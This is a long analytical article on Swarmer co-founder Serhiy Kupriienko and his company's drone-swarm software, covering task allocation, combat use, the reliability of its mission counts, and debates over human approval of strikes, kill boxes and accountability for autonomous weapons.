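# Serhiy Kupriienko of Swarmer: drone swarms, human control and battlefield autonomy

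## Who Kupriienko is and what problem Swarmer set out to solve

Serhiy Kupriienko is the Ukrainian co-founder and global chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that writes software for drones. The software lets a group of drones divide a mission among themselves, so a person gives the group a goal instead of steering each aircraft. Ukrainian forces first used it in combat in spring 2024, on large, heavy drones, according to *Swarmer drone swarm*, an explainer from the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua. English-language sources also spell his first name Serhii or Sergey and his surname Kuprienko.

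Since 2023 he has spoken publicly, often at length, about what such software can do, which decisions people must keep and where autonomous warfare is going. His views are of interest because he builds and sells the systems whose limits he describes. He openly discusses techniques he has seen fail at the front, even navigation components that his own product relies on. He also has a commercial stake. Swarmer has been listed since March 2026, and armies and investors who accept his account of the problem are more likely to buy its software or shares.

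### Career and the founding of the company

Swarmer's prospectus of June 2026, which describes the listed company's business and risks for the US securities regulator, outlines Kupriienko's career. From 2018 he held research posts in Ukraine at Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of smart doorbells and home security devices. In 2021 he became AI manager at Squad Ukraine. He took over as Swarmer's chief executive in January 2024 and has been its global chief executive since September 2025, with his co-founder Alex Fink as chief executive for the United States.

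The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, gives a slightly different account of Kupriienko's career in its 2025 profile of Swarmer. It places him at Amazon before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, leading the AI department of Ring, and doesn't mention Squad. He specialised in computer vision, software that interprets camera images, and says he has 15 years of experience in it. That background seems to have made him sceptical of the field. In *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, a 2025 interview on The Vertical Space podcast, he said that the whole field had trained its models on cats from the internet and had nothing that worked on a battlefield. Swarmer buys its computer vision from outside teams.

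Kupriienko and Fink founded the company in May 2023, as Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* reported, and Fink was its first chief executive. Kupriienko did not hold the top job for roughly the first eight months. Press accounts often simplify this history. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), for example, calls him "the founder" and leaves out Fink.

The idea may be older than the company. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*, Kupriienko says that "we first tested the technology back in 2020", that work on a full product began in 2023, and that $70,000 of personal money funded the early work. He gave no details of the 2020 test. The date seems to conflict with The Air Current's account that he and a colleague turned to robots after Ukraine had mobilised for war, though both could be true if the first test was only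 an experiment.

The team's work in 2023 is better documented. They built their own simulator, then spent three weeks at a field base with drone pilots, and recorded hundreds of test flights. The first combat use came another month and a half later, because the developers kept postponing it until they were satisfied that soldiers would understand the system. They did not apply for state grants. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that the $25,000 offered by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, would have paid for a week or two of work.

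### One drone, one pilot

Kupriienko set out the problem most fully in an interview of 4 July 2024 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 247*). He argued that the drones over Ukraine were not really unmanned, because every one had a pilot on the ground. This was especially true of the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera and that often carries an explosive charge. The cheapest cost $300 to $400, and he expected Ukraine and its allies to send up to 1.5 million drones of all kinds to the front that year. Drone production could grow much faster than the army's supply of pilots.

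Jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite signals a drone needs for control and navigation, made the shortage worse. Kupriienko said many sectors of the front effectively had no GPS. One way to cope was to add a navigator who worked out where the drone was while the pilot flew it, but this was an unattractive option for armies short of people. The other was to equip the drone with more computing power and other means of navigation.

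A Reuters report from the same month, which Kyiv Post carried, gives some outside evidence. When jamming cuts the link, an FPV drone falls or flies straight on. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, said that hit rates were falling constantly, and that most FPV units were hitting with 30 to 50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%. Kupriienko had given a lower range, 15 to 30%, for the well-organised units he worked with, but he was answering a question about drones and enemy deaths, so the two men may have been counting different things.

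Pilots were also targets. The best pilots had to work close to the front, and Kupriienko said Russian forces would use their most expensive missiles to kill them. He wanted to move the work to Kyiv, the Carpathians or another country.

Kupriienko has given different figures for how many people a drone needs. On The Vertical Space he said one to five pilots, depending on the size of the aircraft. In a 2025 interview with DOU, a Ukrainian website for software developers, he said a small drone needs one person and a large one needs two or three. *Co-founder of Ukrainian startup Swarmer*, dev.ua's report on that interview, gives the simplest version of his argument, that ten drones need at least ten people and that sharing out radio frequencies among them works very badly. He also said that a manufacturer will not sell more than 100 drones to a customer outside Ukraine, because the customer lacks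 the people to fly them.

He also makes a broader claim, that a million drones require a million pilots. Taken literally, this is wrong, because an FPV attack drone usually flies once and a pilot who survives can fly many of them one after another. Training isn't especially slow either. He estimates that a talented recruit becomes a professional FPV pilot in two to four weeks, and needs up to as long again to learn to maintain a large reconnaissance drone. When one of the podcast's hosts doubted that a few weeks could be enough, he answered that most of the practice can take place in a simulator. The shortage of pilots matters most when a commander wants many drones in the air at once, and Swarmer's software addresses this case.

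Recruiting more pilots would not solve the second problem, which is coordination. Pilots on the ground cannot see one another's aircraft, so they have to coordinate by talking and looking at maps. Kupriienko said he came to understand this in May 2023, in a session with three or four professional pilots and two ground crew members. He asked them to plan a joint attack on a building as if it were a video game that anyone could pause. At first they objected that they never worked together. After about half an hour they had begun to find combinations they never had time to arrange in a real fight, such as one drone bringing a penetrating charge and the next following with a different one. He said that agreeing on a step like that might take people ten minutes and computers 15 milliseconds. In flight data he had found cases of pilots trying to work as a group, but never more than three. He told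 Reuters that the practical limit was about five drones. The anecdote is his own, and the millisecond figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, but his basic point about talking and map-reading is hard to dispute.

By 2025 many units had found a cheaper answer to jamming in FPV drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so need no radio link. Kupriienko admitted that he had not believed in them. Soldiers liked them because they changed almost nothing in how a unit worked, but each still needs its own pilot. Saving manpower is therefore now a stronger argument for swarming than resisting jamming. Swarming software still needs people, though. Defense One reported that Swarmer's product had cut the crew for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. In October 2025 Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that the main limit on scale was now physical,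 since every drone still needs a team to carry, prepare and check it.

Some of the pilots told him that if the drones flew themselves, commanders would send the pilots to the trenches. He replied that they would each command five, ten or fifty drones instead of one, but they were still afraid of being sent.

### What counts as a swarm

Kupriienko uses "swarm" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. Twenty-five drones that are merely heading in the same direction do not qualify. A light show in which 20,000 drones draw a dragon is automation rather than a swarm, because each drone follows its own pre-programmed route by precise satellite positioning and none reacts to its neighbours. In his usual example, five drones fly at a soldier, who shoots one down. If the other four regroup at once and come in from different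 sides, they are a swarm. He told Mind.ua that the difference is that a swarm constantly re-plans, revising its mission whenever new information arrives.

Kupriienko has had trouble persuading customers that swarming has nothing to do with flying in formation. Generals and large arms companies kept asking which formations his drones flew in. He says he eventually gave up and asked his engineers to add some so he could stop explaining.

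The definition also changes the human's job. A pilot steers one aircraft, while an operator, in Kupriienko's usage, gives the swarm goals, targets, landing zones and priorities, and may not know which drone will carry out a given task. Jim Rutt compared this to promoting an infantryman to platoon leader, and Kupriienko agreed that was fair.

Kupriienko regards one person switching between several drones as micromanagement, not swarming. Coverage of the company tends to blur this distinction. Mind.ua introduced the product as a way for a single pilot to control 10 to 15 aircraft, which is close to what he calls micromanagement. The confusion has some basis in the product, however. In a second DOU interview, given after the stock listing and reported in dev.ua's *There is no single 'king' in architecture*, he said that controlling several drones from one station is one of the system's simplest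 modes. The number of drones per operator therefore does not show that the drones were coordinating with one another. Neither does Swarmer's count of combat missions, because it includes any flight by a drone carrying its software, at any level of autonomy.

### "Ethical Skynet"

Kupriienko told DOU in 2025 that the idea for Swarmer came when he woke up one morning wanting to make "a normal, ethical Skynet", referring to the villainous artificial intelligence in the *Terminator* films. His explanation was at least as much about reliability as ethics. He said he wanted the protection of a system he could trust, without worrying that it would one day fall apart.

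Kupriienko told The Air Current he had in mind "Skynet with ethical principles in place", describing a distributed operating system for robots, meaning common software that runs across many machines and lets them coordinate. He said on The Vertical Space that the project had not started purely from defence, and gave the example of telling a set of garden robots to fix the backyard and leaving them to sort out the mowing and irrigation.

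In 2024 he named one ethical principle that he said had held from the first day: a person must confirm every engagement, meaning every use of a weapon against a particular target. This is usually called having a human in the loop. He also wanted operators to understand what the system was doing and what it would do next. But in the same conversation he was already discussing another arrangement the slogan allows, the kill box, which is a bounded area where a commander authorises attacks in advance and drones can then attack without further confirmation.

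### Where his statements come from

Most of the record consists of interviews. The fullest early one is the 2024 Jim Rutt podcast, but the published text is a rough transcript that neither the show nor Kupriienko revised, and "kill box" appears at one point as "skill box". The Vertical Space interview dates from mid-2025, shortly after Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases. Its hosts know the drone business as investors, and he is franker there than anywhere else about technology that disappointed him. The Air Current in 2025 and Defense One in September 2025 published articles based on interviews, so a journalist chose which of his words to print. English readers know the DOU interviews of 2025 and 2026 mostly through dev.ua's shortened, translated reports.

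Secrecy limits all of these. In Scroll.media's *Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company’s Co-Founder About It* (2025), a reporter asked Kupriienko how many drones the system could combine, and he said he could not answer without approval from Ukraine's General Staff.

The prospectus and Swarmer's other securities filings give the company's account rather than Kupriienko's own. Because US law makes a listed company liable for material misstatements in these filings, its lawyers have a reason to spell out weaknesses that a chief executive can leave out on a podcast.

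## How the software coordinates drones and what it has done in combat

### A three-drone attack on a trench

The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) is the fullest public account of Swarmer's software in use. The technology news and discussion site Slashdot quoted it at length under the same title. The article opens with three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position in the dark and determined among themselves when to strike. A Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software told the newspaper that a common operation uses one reconnaissance drone and two bomber drones to attack a trench.

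The operator, one of a crew of three, sets a zone for the drones to search and orders the attack. The reconnaissance drone finds the enemy position and works out a route for the bombers. The software then chooses which bomber acts and when, based on each one's distance from the target, remaining battery and munitions, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a digest by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI of the Journal's report. Cherevko (2025), summarising the same report for Ukrainska Pravda in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, describes the bombers as large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along the trench line. They keep attacking until the software recognises the target as destroyed. Kupriienko told Defense One that the group can also send back visual confirmation of the damage.

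The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which gives jammers and direction-finders few signals to disrupt or trace but is too infrequent for steering. Between transmissions, the drones handle everything over short radio links to one another. These links are harder to jam because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, so the signal from a drone 100 metres away is 10,000 times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. The drones can avoid collisions but cannot dodge incoming fire, and they navigate separately so that they don't bunch into one large target.

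In 2024, Kupriienko explained on The Jim Rutt Show how the software assigns tasks. It treats each drone as a robot with its own capabilities, current status and estimated success rate for each kind of task, and matches these to the operation's goals and priorities. A drone's role can change in flight. A heavy bomber is slow and makes a poor scout, but after dropping its bombs it can check something nearby if the commander urgently needs the information. He also gave an example, without saying it had happened, in which the software could recommend waiting two hours before an attack because two weeks of data showed that the Russians would have switched off a jammer for maintenance by then.

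Within these limits, the swarm follows standard templates for each type of operation. Kupriienko said this was because a unit at the front always has neighbours, who need to know what the swarm will do next. He said in 2024 that a beginner could learn to use the system in ten minutes, while a professional pilot needed three hours because professionals kept asking "what if?". A year later he told Euromaidan Press that a school leaver needed half an hour, and called the veterans' questions the most valuable.

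### The parts of the system

Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) lists three products from the company's filing for its stock listing. STYX is the command-and-control software the crew uses to plan the mission, define targets and authorise the use of force. MINAS is the AI that manages how the drones behave as a group. TRIDENT is the operating system on each drone, which carries data between the drone and the crew and protects it in transit. Press reports use the names loosely. Mind.ua called the whole product Styx in 2024, and Kabachynskyi's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Firm Swarmer Eyes Nasdaq IPO After $15M Funding Boost* describes all three as swarm management systems.

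A drone needs extra software or a hardware module to join a swarm. In 2024 Kupriienko's "workhorse" was the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, although the software also ran on smaller and much larger machines. He said that only two of the several thousand boards sent to the front had malfunctioned, while power converters, radios, propellers and motors had all caused problems.

Swarmer's first combat version handled only one type of drone, within an hour's flying distance, according to Mind.ua. Oleksandr Arapov, then chief product officer, said the team had cut features it had already built to get safely through the first combat test, and had added a "big red button" that triggered several safeguards and brought a drone home.

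### No single "king"

In Swarmer's decentralised design, each drone plans its own actions and constantly coordinates them with the others. Kupriienko told DOU in a 2026 interview that "there is no single 'king' in the architecture who gives out commands" (dev.ua's translation). Otherwise, the enemy could stop the whole group by destroying or jamming the lead drone or ground station that gave the orders. If the enemy shoots a drone down before it hits its target, another takes over the task. If jamming cuts off the operator, the drones stay in touch with one another and continue the mission they already have.

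Some drones are still harder to lose than others, especially in a small group. The two bombers in the trench attack rely on the reconnaissance drone for their route. If it goes down, one of them has to scout as well, or the attack fails. Re-planning after a loss helps a swarm of twenty more than a swarm of three, and most swarms used in combat have been closer to three.

### When two drones lose contact

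Drones that lose contact with their operator can still share information with each other. Kupriienko's 2024 example deals with the harder problem of drones that cannot communicate with each other.

For example, a person orders a group that includes drones A and B to hit a tank, and jamming then breaks the link between the two. Drone A estimates its own chance of success from its bomb, its battery and its distance to the tank, and gets 0.75. It makes the same calculation for B, using B's last known position and condition, and gets 0.95, so it leaves the tank to B. B, working from the same data, gets the same two estimates and attacks. The drones synchronise again once they leave the jammed area.

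The drones don't need to exchange messages when deciding which one attacks. Each drone has a snapshot of the whole group and follows the same rule, attacking only if its own estimate is the highest. Two equal estimates would need a tie-breaker, such as the lower serial number. Kupriienko said the same calculation would work for 200 drones. With ten targets, each of those drones would have to make 2,000 estimates, which a computer can do quickly but a group of pilots cannot.

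He did not discuss what happens if the two drones' data differ. The cases below are inferences from his description, not reported behaviour. They assume that each drone keeps updating its own estimate after the link breaks, but has only the old estimate for the other drone.

| Change after contact is lost | Drone A's figures | Drone B's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.75, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.95 | B attacks |
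| A finds itself closer to the tank than expected | A 0.97, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.95 | Both attack |
| B's battery drains faster than expected | A 0.75, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.60 | Neither attacks |

If both drones attack, they waste bombs and may end up in the same place, though a commander might not mind if the target is valuable. If neither attacks, the tank survives. The tank also survives if the enemy shoots B down just after the link breaks, because A is still waiting for B.

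One remedy is to make both drones decide from the old snapshot and ignore later updates. They then agree, but sometimes on the wrong drone. In the last row, B would attack with a chance of 0.60 while A, with 0.75, held back. This remedy works only if the snapshots match. If B's final update reached A but B never received the acknowledgement, B cannot tell which version A is using. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

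Engineers usually settle for a time limit. Drone A could wait a few minutes, check the tank for damage, and attack if it found none. In Swarmer's system, the practice of attacking until the target is recognisably destroyed would have much the same effect, provided the remaining drone can see it.

### Combat use

Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines, about a year before the Journal's September 2025 article, and later turned it against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times. Analysts told the newspaper that these were the first known routine swarm attacks in combat. The officer is the best witness so far because he uses the software and doesn't sell it, but the reports do not name him, and he could speak in detail only for his own unit.

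With Swarmer's software, the crew for a group of three drones falls from nine people to three, or from three per aircraft to one. The starting figure fits Kupriienko's estimate that a large drone needs two or three people. The reduction is large for an army short of people, but it is still far from one operator commanding dozens of drones. The ratio would improve if the same three people could run eight drones. The figure also seems to leave out the ground teams that Kupriienko regards as the main limit on scale. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured the reduction.

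Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an outside assessment from August, credits Swarmer with "elements of real swarm behavior": drones that share out reconnaissance and strike roles, react to losses and adjust their routes without a separate human command for each decision. It found no public evidence that the hundreds of Shahed attack drones in a Russian raid divide up targets among themselves, and says they mostly fly assigned routes. It concludes that neither side had yet used true swarms at scale. Its evidence on Swarmer may not be independent of the Journal's, because it gives the same figures of three, eight and twenty-five drones. It also lists twenty-five under combat deployments, whereas Kupriienko had given that number as the size of a test.

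The Ukrainian government was promoting a simpler system in late 2026. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes an operator marking an area on a map and software calculating routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand in the last minutes. The ministry credited the technology with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but did not name Swarmer or any other supplier. Kupriienko would probably not call this a swarm, since the drones do not appear to redistribute tasks. The battalion was among the first to use even this simpler system routinely for logistics.

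### What the mission count measures

Swarmer's most prominent statistic is its number of combat missions. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that soldiers had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software, and Euromaidan Press reported over 82,000 the next month. In February 2026 Swarmer announced more than 100,000. On a May earnings call, Alex Fink repeated that number and said the missions came from nearly 50 military units (MarketBeat transcript, 2026). Some reports give much lower counts. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which repeated the Journal's findings, put the number at more than 10,000.

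The total Swarmer reports has hardly changed since. In its third-quarter results of November 2026, the company still claimed "more than 100,000". The count rose by about 12,000 between September and October 2025, and at that pace it would have passed 200,000 by the end of the following summer. "More than 100,000" would still be true, but a listed company has good reason to publish a larger number when it has one, so use of the software may have slowed.

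It is also unclear when combat use began. The February announcement dates the first combat deployment to April 2024, but other company documents put first combat use in 2023. The mine-laying that the Journal described began later than both dates. The dates would be consistent if the earliest missions used single drones and swarms came later, but the company has not explained the difference.

A larger problem is that the count is not limited to swarms. The June 2026 prospectus refers to "varying degrees of autonomy", so a drone flying alone can count the same as one in a coordinated attack. If each of the nearly 50 units had flown a hundred three-drone swarms, as the officer's unit did, swarms would account for roughly 15,000 flights, about a fifth of the 70,000 that Kupriienko claimed that month. The true share could be higher, since "more than a hundred" is a minimum and some units may fly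 far more often. It could also be much lower, if few units flew swarms at all. The count is decent evidence that soldiers use the software widely, but it doesn't show how many swarm attacks took place.

### Swarm sizes

Claims about swarm size have not risen steadily. In 2024 Kupriienko's company said the software could already combine 10 to 15 drones and could technically launch 100, but that teaching them to communicate was the real challenge. Elbuz's *Drone Swarm Control* gives the size of the groups then under control as three to five drones, close to what the officer described in 2025. It is a weak source, a repost of an interview from late 2024.

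| Number of drones | What the number refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual group in combat, 2025 | Officer quoted by The Wall Street Journal |
| Up to 8 | Largest group reported in combat, 2025 | Same officer, on other units |
| 10–15 | Claimed capability, 2024 | Mind.ua |
| 20 or more | Potential for one operator, October 2025 | Kupriienko in Euromaidan Press |
| Up to 25 | Largest test by September 2025 | Kupriienko in The Wall Street Journal |
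| 100 | Test in preparation, September 2025 | Cherevko |
| Up to 690 | Design capacity | *Drone Swarms Go to War* |
| Thousands | Target for 2026 | Swarmer |

The largest swarm reported in combat is thus about a third the size of the largest reported test, and little more than one per cent of the software's design capacity. Kupriienko has acknowledged part of this gap, telling Euromaidan Press that the numbers in practice were still below the potential. Swarmer's competitors have a similar gap. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the drone software company Auterion had demonstrated at least 20 drones with a system built for hundreds.

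Software can simulate any number of drones, so a design capacity is easy to state, but radio links can carry only so much data. Cherevko reports that at one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. If every drone sent a separate update to every other, three drones would need 6 messages per round, 25 would need 600 and 690 would need 475,410. Broadcasting one update to everyone cuts this to one message per drone, but the drones still have to share the same airtime. A swarm of hundreds would probably have to limit the information each drone receives about the others, but the snapshot method works best when every drone has the same information.

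### Hit rates and failures

No independent public figure appears to exist for how often Swarmer's swarms hit their targets. The officer's account gives a number of uses but no success rate, and the company's count does not separate successful missions from failed ones. Kupriienko's figure of 15 to 30% described skilled drone units in general. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* reported an estimate from Max Makarchuk of Brave1 that AI could raise hit rates to 80%, but this was a projection for Ukrainian drones as a whole.

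A useful test would compare drones of the same type, carrying the same bombs against similar targets, when separate pilots fly them and when the swarm software coordinates them. It would also need to count the aircraft lost and the people involved, because swarm drones cost more, according to Cherevko, which may limit how many the army buys. If a swarm hits no more often than separately piloted drones, it could still be worth the higher price because it needs fewer people.

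## Who decides to strike: human approval, kill boxes and fixed rules

Kupriienko has described two ways of keeping a person in charge of choosing targets. An operator can approve each target, or an officer can approve an area and let the drones choose targets inside it. He presents both as human control, but an officer who approves an area may know very little about what the drones will hit there.

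### Approving each target

In *Sergey Kuprienko on Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, a July 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Kupriienko said the software could call off an attack it determined was impossible, switch to another drone or find another way to do the job. He said it could attack only targets that a person had confirmed.

A year later, on The Vertical Space, he gave an example of this, which he called "seek and hit". The operator marks an area and sends 10 to 15 drones, some scouts and some armed. The operator can also mark places to avoid, such as the position of a friendly air-defence unit that fires at anything in the air. The drones work out their own routes. The operator then watches video from one or more of them and marks targets on the screen, but doesn't choose which drone will attack. If the operator marks infantry, a drone with an anti-infantry charge takes the task.

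Kupriienko wanted a person to mark the targets here because friend-or-foe identification is more likely to fail within 10 to 15 kilometres. He told The Air Current that this was a "core problem" of any military engagement, with or without drones.

Approval protects people only if the operator has time to look. Kupriienko said commanders were delighted by the prospect of having another drone ready to strike every ten seconds once the group reached its destination. An operator who approved strikes at that rate would have ten seconds for each target. People who supervise automated systems also tend to accept whatever the machine proposes, especially when they are busy. Seek and hit partly avoids this because the operator picks the target, but it would lose that advantage if the software began proposing targets.

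The radio link also limits how quickly a person can approve strikes. Approving twenty targets would take about twenty minutes at one approval per transmission and one transmission a minute, as in the trench attack. Sending all twenty approvals together would be faster, but some targets would probably have moved by the time the last drone reached them.

The scope of each approval also matters. If an operator approves a whole trench as a single target, that approval can cover all fifty bombs the two bombers carry. Nobody approves the later bombs separately, even if a soldier has tried to surrender after the tenth.

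### Approving an area

Kupriienko brought up the kill box when Rutt asked whether waiting for a person would be a serious handicap in a dogfight between drones. He imagined a hundred drones fighting a hundred others, and said Swarmer was still looking for the right rules for such a battle. He proposed that a person mark off a block of airspace and declare everything inside it hostile, and that the system then act alone there, with that person responsible for any collateral damage.

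Suppose twenty enemy drones are approaching. If a person has to confirm every engagement, the defence needs twenty approvals. With a kill box, the person approves an area rather than a list of targets, so the defence needs only one. That would not change if there were forty drones, or if five of the twenty turned out to be friendly.

The case for a kill box is strongest in a battle between swarms, where people really are too slow to decide and a mistake will usually destroy a machine with nobody on board. But a friendly helicopter could fly into the box, and falling wreckage could harm people on the ground. Kupriienko, who lives near Kyiv, told Rutt about toxic debris coming down near his house after air defences had shot down Russian missiles. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, a scholarly article on military robotics, notes the concern that swarms could interact in unpredictable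 ways, making escalation more likely. However thoroughly each side tests its software, it can't test it against the enemy's.

By 2025 Kupriienko was applying the idea to targets on the ground. In his example on The Vertical Space, the box measures 500 by 500 metres and lies 35 kilometres away. An officer takes responsibility for saying that it contains no civilians or friendly forces. Five drones carrying ten munitions in total then fly there, look for vehicles that have not already been destroyed, and hit them without further approval. He compared this to sending in a squad of special forces.

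This considerably loosened the 2024 proposal. He had justified the kill box by the speed of air combat, but a person has plenty of time to look at a parked lorry. The practical difficulty at 35 kilometres is more likely to be keeping a video link open. That explains why autonomy would be useful, but it is weaker support for the claim that autonomy is safe.

Kupriienko describes the kill box as a NATO standard, and the term does come from Western military doctrine. In American doctrine, a kill box lets aircrews attack ground targets without coordinating each strike with the commander who set it up. The crews still have to identify their targets and follow their rules of engagement. Kupriienko's version goes further because software also identifies the targets.

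### What can go wrong inside the box

At 60 kilometres an hour, drones would take 35 minutes to reach a box 35 kilometres away. Unless another aircraft was watching the box, the officer's assurance that it was empty of civilians would be at least that old when the drones arrived. A family could drive in during that time. Somebody would then have to notice the car and send the drones a message cancelling the attack. If jamming blocked the message, the drones would carry on with the attack.

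An approval could instead expire unless the officer renewed it. That would protect people who entered the box late, but it would also let the enemy stop an attack by jamming the renewal. Armies buy autonomous drones largely to keep jamming from stopping attacks, so they may not want the safeguard.

The drones also have to locate the box accurately. Kupriienko said that in one project his engineers expected the navigation system to miss its point by 300 metres and built the targeting stage to cope with that. A drone that aimed for the centre of his 500-metre box and missed by 300 metres could end up 50 metres outside it. Later stages may well help it find a vehicle, but the vehicle could be outside the box.

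Kupriienko's rule of keeping more human control near the front makes sense for protecting friendly troops, who are unlikely to be 35 kilometres behind enemy lines. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because many front-line settlements are nearly empty, while people still live in occupied towns farther back. The danger to civilians may therefore be greater where he would give the drones more freedom.

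Alexander Kokhanovskyy, of another Ukrainian manufacturer, has described a much cruder version of the idea. He told New Scientist that his company's drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial without any human direction. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and struck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths. Nobody could watch or recall the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He said his company had not repeated the trial, which the Ukrainian government has not confirmed.

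In Kupriienko's ground example, an officer vouches for the area and the drones may attack only vehicles. This account includes neither safeguard. But once the drones have left and lost their link, both kinds of attack depend on the software to recognise a mistake.

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. Swarmer's ground kill box seems to fall outside that policy, though Kupriienko did not say that any unit had used it.

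### Later wording

In October 2025 Kupriienko sounded stricter again. He told Euromaidan Press that "the final decision to strike remains with the person" and that, as in a classical army, command gives permission to eliminate a specific target. He did not mention kill boxes.

He made one change in the other direction. In 2024 he had said the software could change the drone, but now he said it could "change the target". This matters little if a person then approves the new target, but if the original approval carries over, an operator who agreed to an attack on a tank may find that the drones have bombed a truck. His insistence on a final human decision suggests that a person would approve the new target, and the different wording may come from an imprecise translation, but an army buying the system would still want to check.

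Swarmer's June 2026 prospectus is no more definite. In it, the company promises human authority over lethal force but also describes the AI's decisions as "pre-authorized" by an operator. This could mean that an operator approves an attack on one tank and the software chooses which drone carries it out, or that an officer approves strikes within a 25-hectare area and the software chooses everything else. The wording lets Swarmer sell both arrangements under the same description. A buyer would need to know whether the operator authorises a target or an area, how long the authorisation lasts and whether anyone can withdraw it during the flight.

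### Rules around the model

Kupriienko wants fixed rules to limit what a trained model can do even after a person has approved an attack. He told Rutt that Swarmer's software makes decisions on two levels. A model trained on simulations and other data generates proposed actions, and strict rules limit which of them the drones can carry out. The kill box is one of these rules. If the proposed target is a vehicle that the software places outside the box, the rule blocks the attack, regardless of the model's confidence level. He described the same design to Mind.ua as an algorithmic framework "for what the model can and cannot do".

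He accepted that a less restricted model might find better tactics, but operators would find it harder to understand what the drones were doing and what they would do next. He put understanding ahead of efficiency for now, and expected to revisit the choice in a year or two. In his 2025 interview with The Air Current, he still presented clarity to the operator as the answer to soldiers' fear of AI. He does not appear to have announced a change since, although the two years have now passed.

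The same preference explains why he opposes using chatbot-style models in combat. He joked to Rutt that he would shoot the first person to bring ChatGPT to the battlefield, and added that it was a very bad idea for the moment. He objected to putting a system in charge of weapons when people cannot readily predict its behaviour. That objection would not rule out a chatbot that helped staff write reports.

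Fixed rules, which Kupriienko calls the cage, limit the model's choices. They work well for things the software can measure, such as a drone's remaining battery or the type of bomb it carries, but they cannot correct false information. A rule against attacking outside the kill box fails if the drone has the wrong position, and a rule against attacking civilian vehicles fails if the recognition software labels a bus as an army truck.

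### Would software make fewer mistakes?

Kupriienko told Rutt that AI would decide faster than people, make far fewer mistakes and be able to explain its reasons. He described soldiers who come under mortar fire from part of a forest and are so angry that they want to destroy the forest regardless of the consequences. Rutt gave the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed villagers during the Vietnam War, as another example, and said that AIs don't get mad.

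They are right that anger and fear lead soldiers to commit atrocities, but the argument is weaker for a kill box because a person still decides where to put it. A commander who has just lost soldiers to mortars can draw one around the forest. Requiring confirmation of each target would at least make somebody look at what was there.

In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to wanted people in the loop because it did not yet trust the technology. Drones could already combine target recognition with autonomous flight and strike by themselves. The military did not let them, because mistakes and false positives (reports of a target where there is none) were still much too common.

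Her account is better evidence about current systems than Kupriienko's general claim, since these organisations would benefit most from full autonomy. Kupriienko himself supported her account in 2025, when he listed target recognition among the immature technologies that Swarmer had to work around. His claim is more plausible as a prediction about well-built future systems, and he did say that it depends on developers building the AI properly.

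Even if drones made fewer errors than soldiers, the errors would not be equivalent. Kupriienko sees an advantage in being able to give every drone a new ability almost at once, but a fault can spread the same way. One frightened soldier may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, whereas a model with that weakness will repeat the mistake on every drone that runs it until someone notices.

### Explaining a strike

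Kupriienko's claim that AI can explain itself is convincing for the part of the system that Swarmer writes. In his example of two drones and a tank, an investigator with both drones' records could see which estimates led one to attack and the other to hold back.

It is much harder to explain why a recognition model decided that a group of pixels was a tank. Rutt made this point about deep neural networks, which most modern computer vision uses, and Kupriienko agreed. Swarmer's own software may therefore make it clear why a particular drone attacked, but explaining why the target was identified as military would require explaining a supplier's model.

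In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, lists what a good record could contain: whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its identification, when each step happened, and whether the identification fluctuated before it settled. He wants such records to be a basic requirement, but says they are not enough. An enemy could feed a swarm slightly false information for weeks, and the swarm's logs would still look consistent. Investigators would also need evidence that the input data was accurate.

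A bomber drone that returns can bring back its logs, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own unless it has already sent a copy. Small Wars Journal warns that drones operating without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor video, which would make unlawful attacks easier to deny.

### Who answers for a mistake

Kupriienko says the person who sets the kill box is responsible for the consequences. This has an advantage over leaving engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state to blame one another, because it makes a specific person responsible before the attack begins.

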